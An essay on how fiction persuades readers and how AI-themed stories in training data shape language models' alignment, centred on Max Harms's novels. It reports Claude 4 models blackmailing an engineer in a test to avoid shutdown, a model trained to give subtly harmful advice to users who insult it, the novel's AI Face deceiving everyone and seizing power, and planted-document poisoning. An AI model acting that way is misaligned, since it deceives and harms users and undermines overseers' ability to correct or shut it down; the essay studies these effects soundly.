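Detail makes a claim feel true, even though every added detail makes it less probable. If a story depends on ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Harms thinks that people treat detail as a sign of contact with the real world, and that good fiction exploits this. Readers are also less defensive with a novel than with an argument. In *Red Heart*, he could write several kinds of Chinese communist without stopping to refute them, because they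 were only characters. A thriller can also hold someone's attention for 300 pages over a weekend, while most people never read 300 consecutive pages of dry non-fiction. An author can choose the answers to awkward questions within the story. A reader who would dispute whether today's models seek power can accept that the one in the story does, and think about what follows. People also remember what is cool, exciting or funny much better than they remember statistics.

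Harms admits that all of this is "dual-use", with the possible exception of the lowered defences. He once read in a science-fiction novel that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World, remembered it as a surprising fact, and repeated it to someone he wanted to impress. Even the possible exception seems unwarranted, since a reader whose defences are down will accept a falsehood as easily as a truth.

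He suggests that readers correct for excessive detail by changing the details and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If a story's disaster depends on a careless guard, the reader should ask what would happen with a careful one. This test is useful for *Crystal Society*, which has drawn the complaint that the robot's keepers act like idiots. He told 80,000 Hours that AI is dangerous because so many different stories end badly, which a single novel can't show.

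### What the experiments on persuasion found

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard statistically combined the results of earlier experiments on how stories affect people. Exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, 0.19 with attitudes, 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, though only five studies had measured behaviour. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who got the story agrees with it more than about 63% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

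That effect is real but modest, and it doesn't establish that fiction is more effective than non-fiction. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 25 studies of health messages, Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li found a correlation of only 0.06, and printed stories on their own had no significant effect. Simon Zebregs and colleagues, also in 2015, compared stories with statistics directly and found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change what people intended to do. Harms's claim that stories are often more potent than facts is therefore too strong as a general rule, at least for people who have agreed to read both. His point about attention still holds, because most people won't read the statistics outside a laboratory.

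The evidence for his warning about falsehood is better. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed the readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) put wrong answers to general-knowledge questions into short stories. Readers later gave some of these answers in a test, and sometimes believed they had known them before reading the story. Harms's mistake about Disney World was apparently of this common kind.

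Nearly all these experiments used short texts, but a trilogy takes weeks to read. It might persuade readers more because they spend so long with it, or less because it contains so many ideas that none stands out.

### Caution or affection

Readers who like Face could come away afraid of AI, fond of it, or both. Someone can think that a mind like hers would matter morally and also that nobody should build one. But fear and fondness favor different choices when someone has to decide whether to switch a machine off.

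A commenter on Harms's essay cites the philosopher Richard Rorty, who argued that moral progress depends less on principles than on stories that lead people to recognise others as persons. The commenter says that, by this reasoning, films like *WALL-E* are preparing us to see robots as persons, which is a mistake while there are good reasons not to build machines that want to go on living. Harms similarly criticises gentle tales in which a robot connects with nature. Face's story works much as Rorty describes, since it can make readers want a captive machine to get free.

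A few experiments have tested how stories affect people's feelings about robots. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) gave people a science-fiction story, an information leaflet or nothing before introducing them to a humanlike robot, and those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a small crawling toy robot with a mallet, and people hesitated longer when the toy had a name and a backstory. So a little narrative can make people warmer towards a machine, but neither study measured views on the dangers of AI or involved a scheming machine.

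Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question for Face, though it would be easy to run. Researchers could give one group her first chapter and another the same events retold by Mira Gallo, the worried head of ethics, then ask both groups how dangerous such a robot is and whether it would be wrong to erase it. If the effect were about as large as Braddock and Dillard's average for beliefs, roughly 130 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

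The reviews suggest that readers take different lessons from the novels. One reviewer said *Crystal Society* made her think about how her own brain works. Another was inspired to become a super-wealthy, brilliant philanthropist who steers humanity through adversity. That goal is closer to Face's ambition than to Harms's advice. The novelist Daystar Eld hoped *Red Heart* would help people see that they are more on the same side than they think.

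### A book against arms races

That last reaction would please Harms, who wrote *Red Heart* partly to criticize arms races. He told 80,000 Hours that it is "incredibly stupid" to argue that we must build AGI before a bad person or the Chinese government does. But he worries that some readers will draw the opposite lesson, and a simple calculation shows how they could.

Joining an AI race can leave a country worse off than staying out, because competition makes both sides hurry and lowers the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. Suppose a country values winning and keeping control at 100, its rival winning and keeping control at 20, and nobody being in control at 0. The rival is already racing. If the country stays out, it can expect 20 times the chance that the rival keeps control. If it joins and wins half the time, it can expect 60 times the chance that the winner keeps control.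 Joining would be three times as good if those chances were equal. But if the chance is 40% for a rival working alone and 10% in a race, staying out is worth 8 and joining is worth 6.

A reader who finishes *Red Heart* impressed by the secret Chinese laboratory and by how well Yunna turned out has become more confident that the rival is racing and that the winner will keep control. Both beliefs make joining the race look better. A reader who mainly remembers how much luck the characters needed may draw the conclusion Harms wanted. He made that conclusion harder to reach by writing an exciting spy story about a Chinese project that is ahead of everyone, because the excitement depends on taking the project seriously.

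The interviewer asked if a novel might be too persuasive, since readers spend five or ten hours with it. Harms answered that any conversation carries that risk, and that he would rather have sceptical readers who think hard about arms races than readers who agree with him. He said that people who reach the right conclusion in the wrong way may later start something like OpenAI. In his essay, he advises authors to point out where they are unsure and let readers think about it before the plot gives an answer.

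### Models as readers

Language models learn by predicting text, including a great deal of science fiction. Since anyone may copy *Crystal Society*, it may well be in some training sets, though no developer has said so. The worry is that when a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model will base its behaviour on the stories about scheming robots in its training data. The researcher Alex Turner popularised the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" for this in 2025.

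Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed most discussion of AI, including evil machines like HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For two others, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed AIs behaving well. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots.

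The researchers then put the models in thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. One set of questions had matching synthetic documents, but there were none for the other set, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
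|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples did little harm, and none on the textbook questions, perhaps because the web already has plenty of bad examples. The good examples helped a lot, even after all the models had gone through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has seen a lot of it.

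These were small models answering questions with two answer choices, and the team had the resources to train each version only once. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three to reason using mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and the copies trained on them both did as well as the third or better. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average scores.

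OpenAI's researchers suspect that a document about AI makes the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly. If so, a model might learn from Face that deception is something to watch for. This is speculative, but it is at least as consistent with these results as the fear that she is a bad influence.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. They added kindly AI characters to out-of-copyright stories, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, travels with a steadfast AI companion. They also made nearly 29,000 stories about an invented being of perfect character. Both sets did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers point out that much of a story is scenery and plot, that their stories seldom involved the high-stakes choices in the test, and that the small models may have been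 unable to apply the stories' lessons to those choices.

Anthropic had better results. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that where safety training had left a gap, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They thought this expectation most likely came from science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits their explanation.

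Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories in which an AI lives up to the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude. None was specifically about blackmail, but training on them, together with documents about the principles, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. These stories narrated the AI's inner life, showing it setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm. The researchers wanted to show the reasons for an action along with the action, which is also why Harms puts readers inside Face's head. They don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

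The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* treats this as the adoption of its writer's earlier proposal for fiction that gives AIs role models. The Hyperstition AI project has also taken up the idea and supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of such stories.

Language models can also pick up behavior from human characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, somebody insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model responded the same way in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user was polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in less than 1% of conversations with rude users.

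A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* is relevant to Face. The characters helped equally well with every task, but the narration hinted through their body language that they liked or disliked spreadsheets. Models trained on stories whose characters seemed to like spreadsheets chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 66% of the time, compared with 43% for neutral narration and 16% for stories whose characters seemed to dislike them. The models picked up the preference even though no character said it aloud. In *Crystal Society*, the narration likewise reveals what Face wants, while the robot's spoken words are mostly polite and helpful.

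The models also copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. When the two had different odd habits, the model adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. Whether the character was human or an AI seemed to matter much less. Face is patient and attentive to the people she deceives, so a model might copy her more than it would a raging computer. But in another comparison, the model copied honest helpers more than characters who only seemed helpful, which suggests that Face's deception might make a model copy her less.

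### Why none of this measures one novel

Tice and colleagues added documents about bad AIs to one model's training data. If *Crystal Society* is about 250,000 tokens long, those documents were equal in length to some 22,000 copies of it. They raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on one set of questions and did not raise it on the other. If the six-point effect scaled with the amount of text, a single copy would raise the rate by less than 0.0003 percentage points, which no test of this kind could detect.

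A novel's effect on a model may not shrink in proportion to its share of the training data. The hundred harmful stories in *Story Imprinting* total at most 100,000 words, which is probably shorter than *Crystal Society*. Other researchers have found that the number of planted documents needed to give a model a hidden habit hardly grows with the size of the training set. But those hundred stories repeated a single pattern, and the model trained on them at the very end, in a small set of similar stories. Mixing such stories with text more like ordinary training data made some of the effects much weaker. A novel is much more varied than those stories, and a model trains on it among billions of other pages.

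The synthetic stories also had a clear moral that their makers chose in advance. In the trilogy, by contrast, Sacrifice obeys and dies as a result, Heart is kind and seizes power, and Face lies to everyone and becomes a god. A developer who wanted to know what a model learns from the trilogy would have to train it once with the books and once without, then repeat the comparison enough times to separate the books' effect from chance. According to Tice and colleagues, a single run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, even for a model far smaller than today's best.
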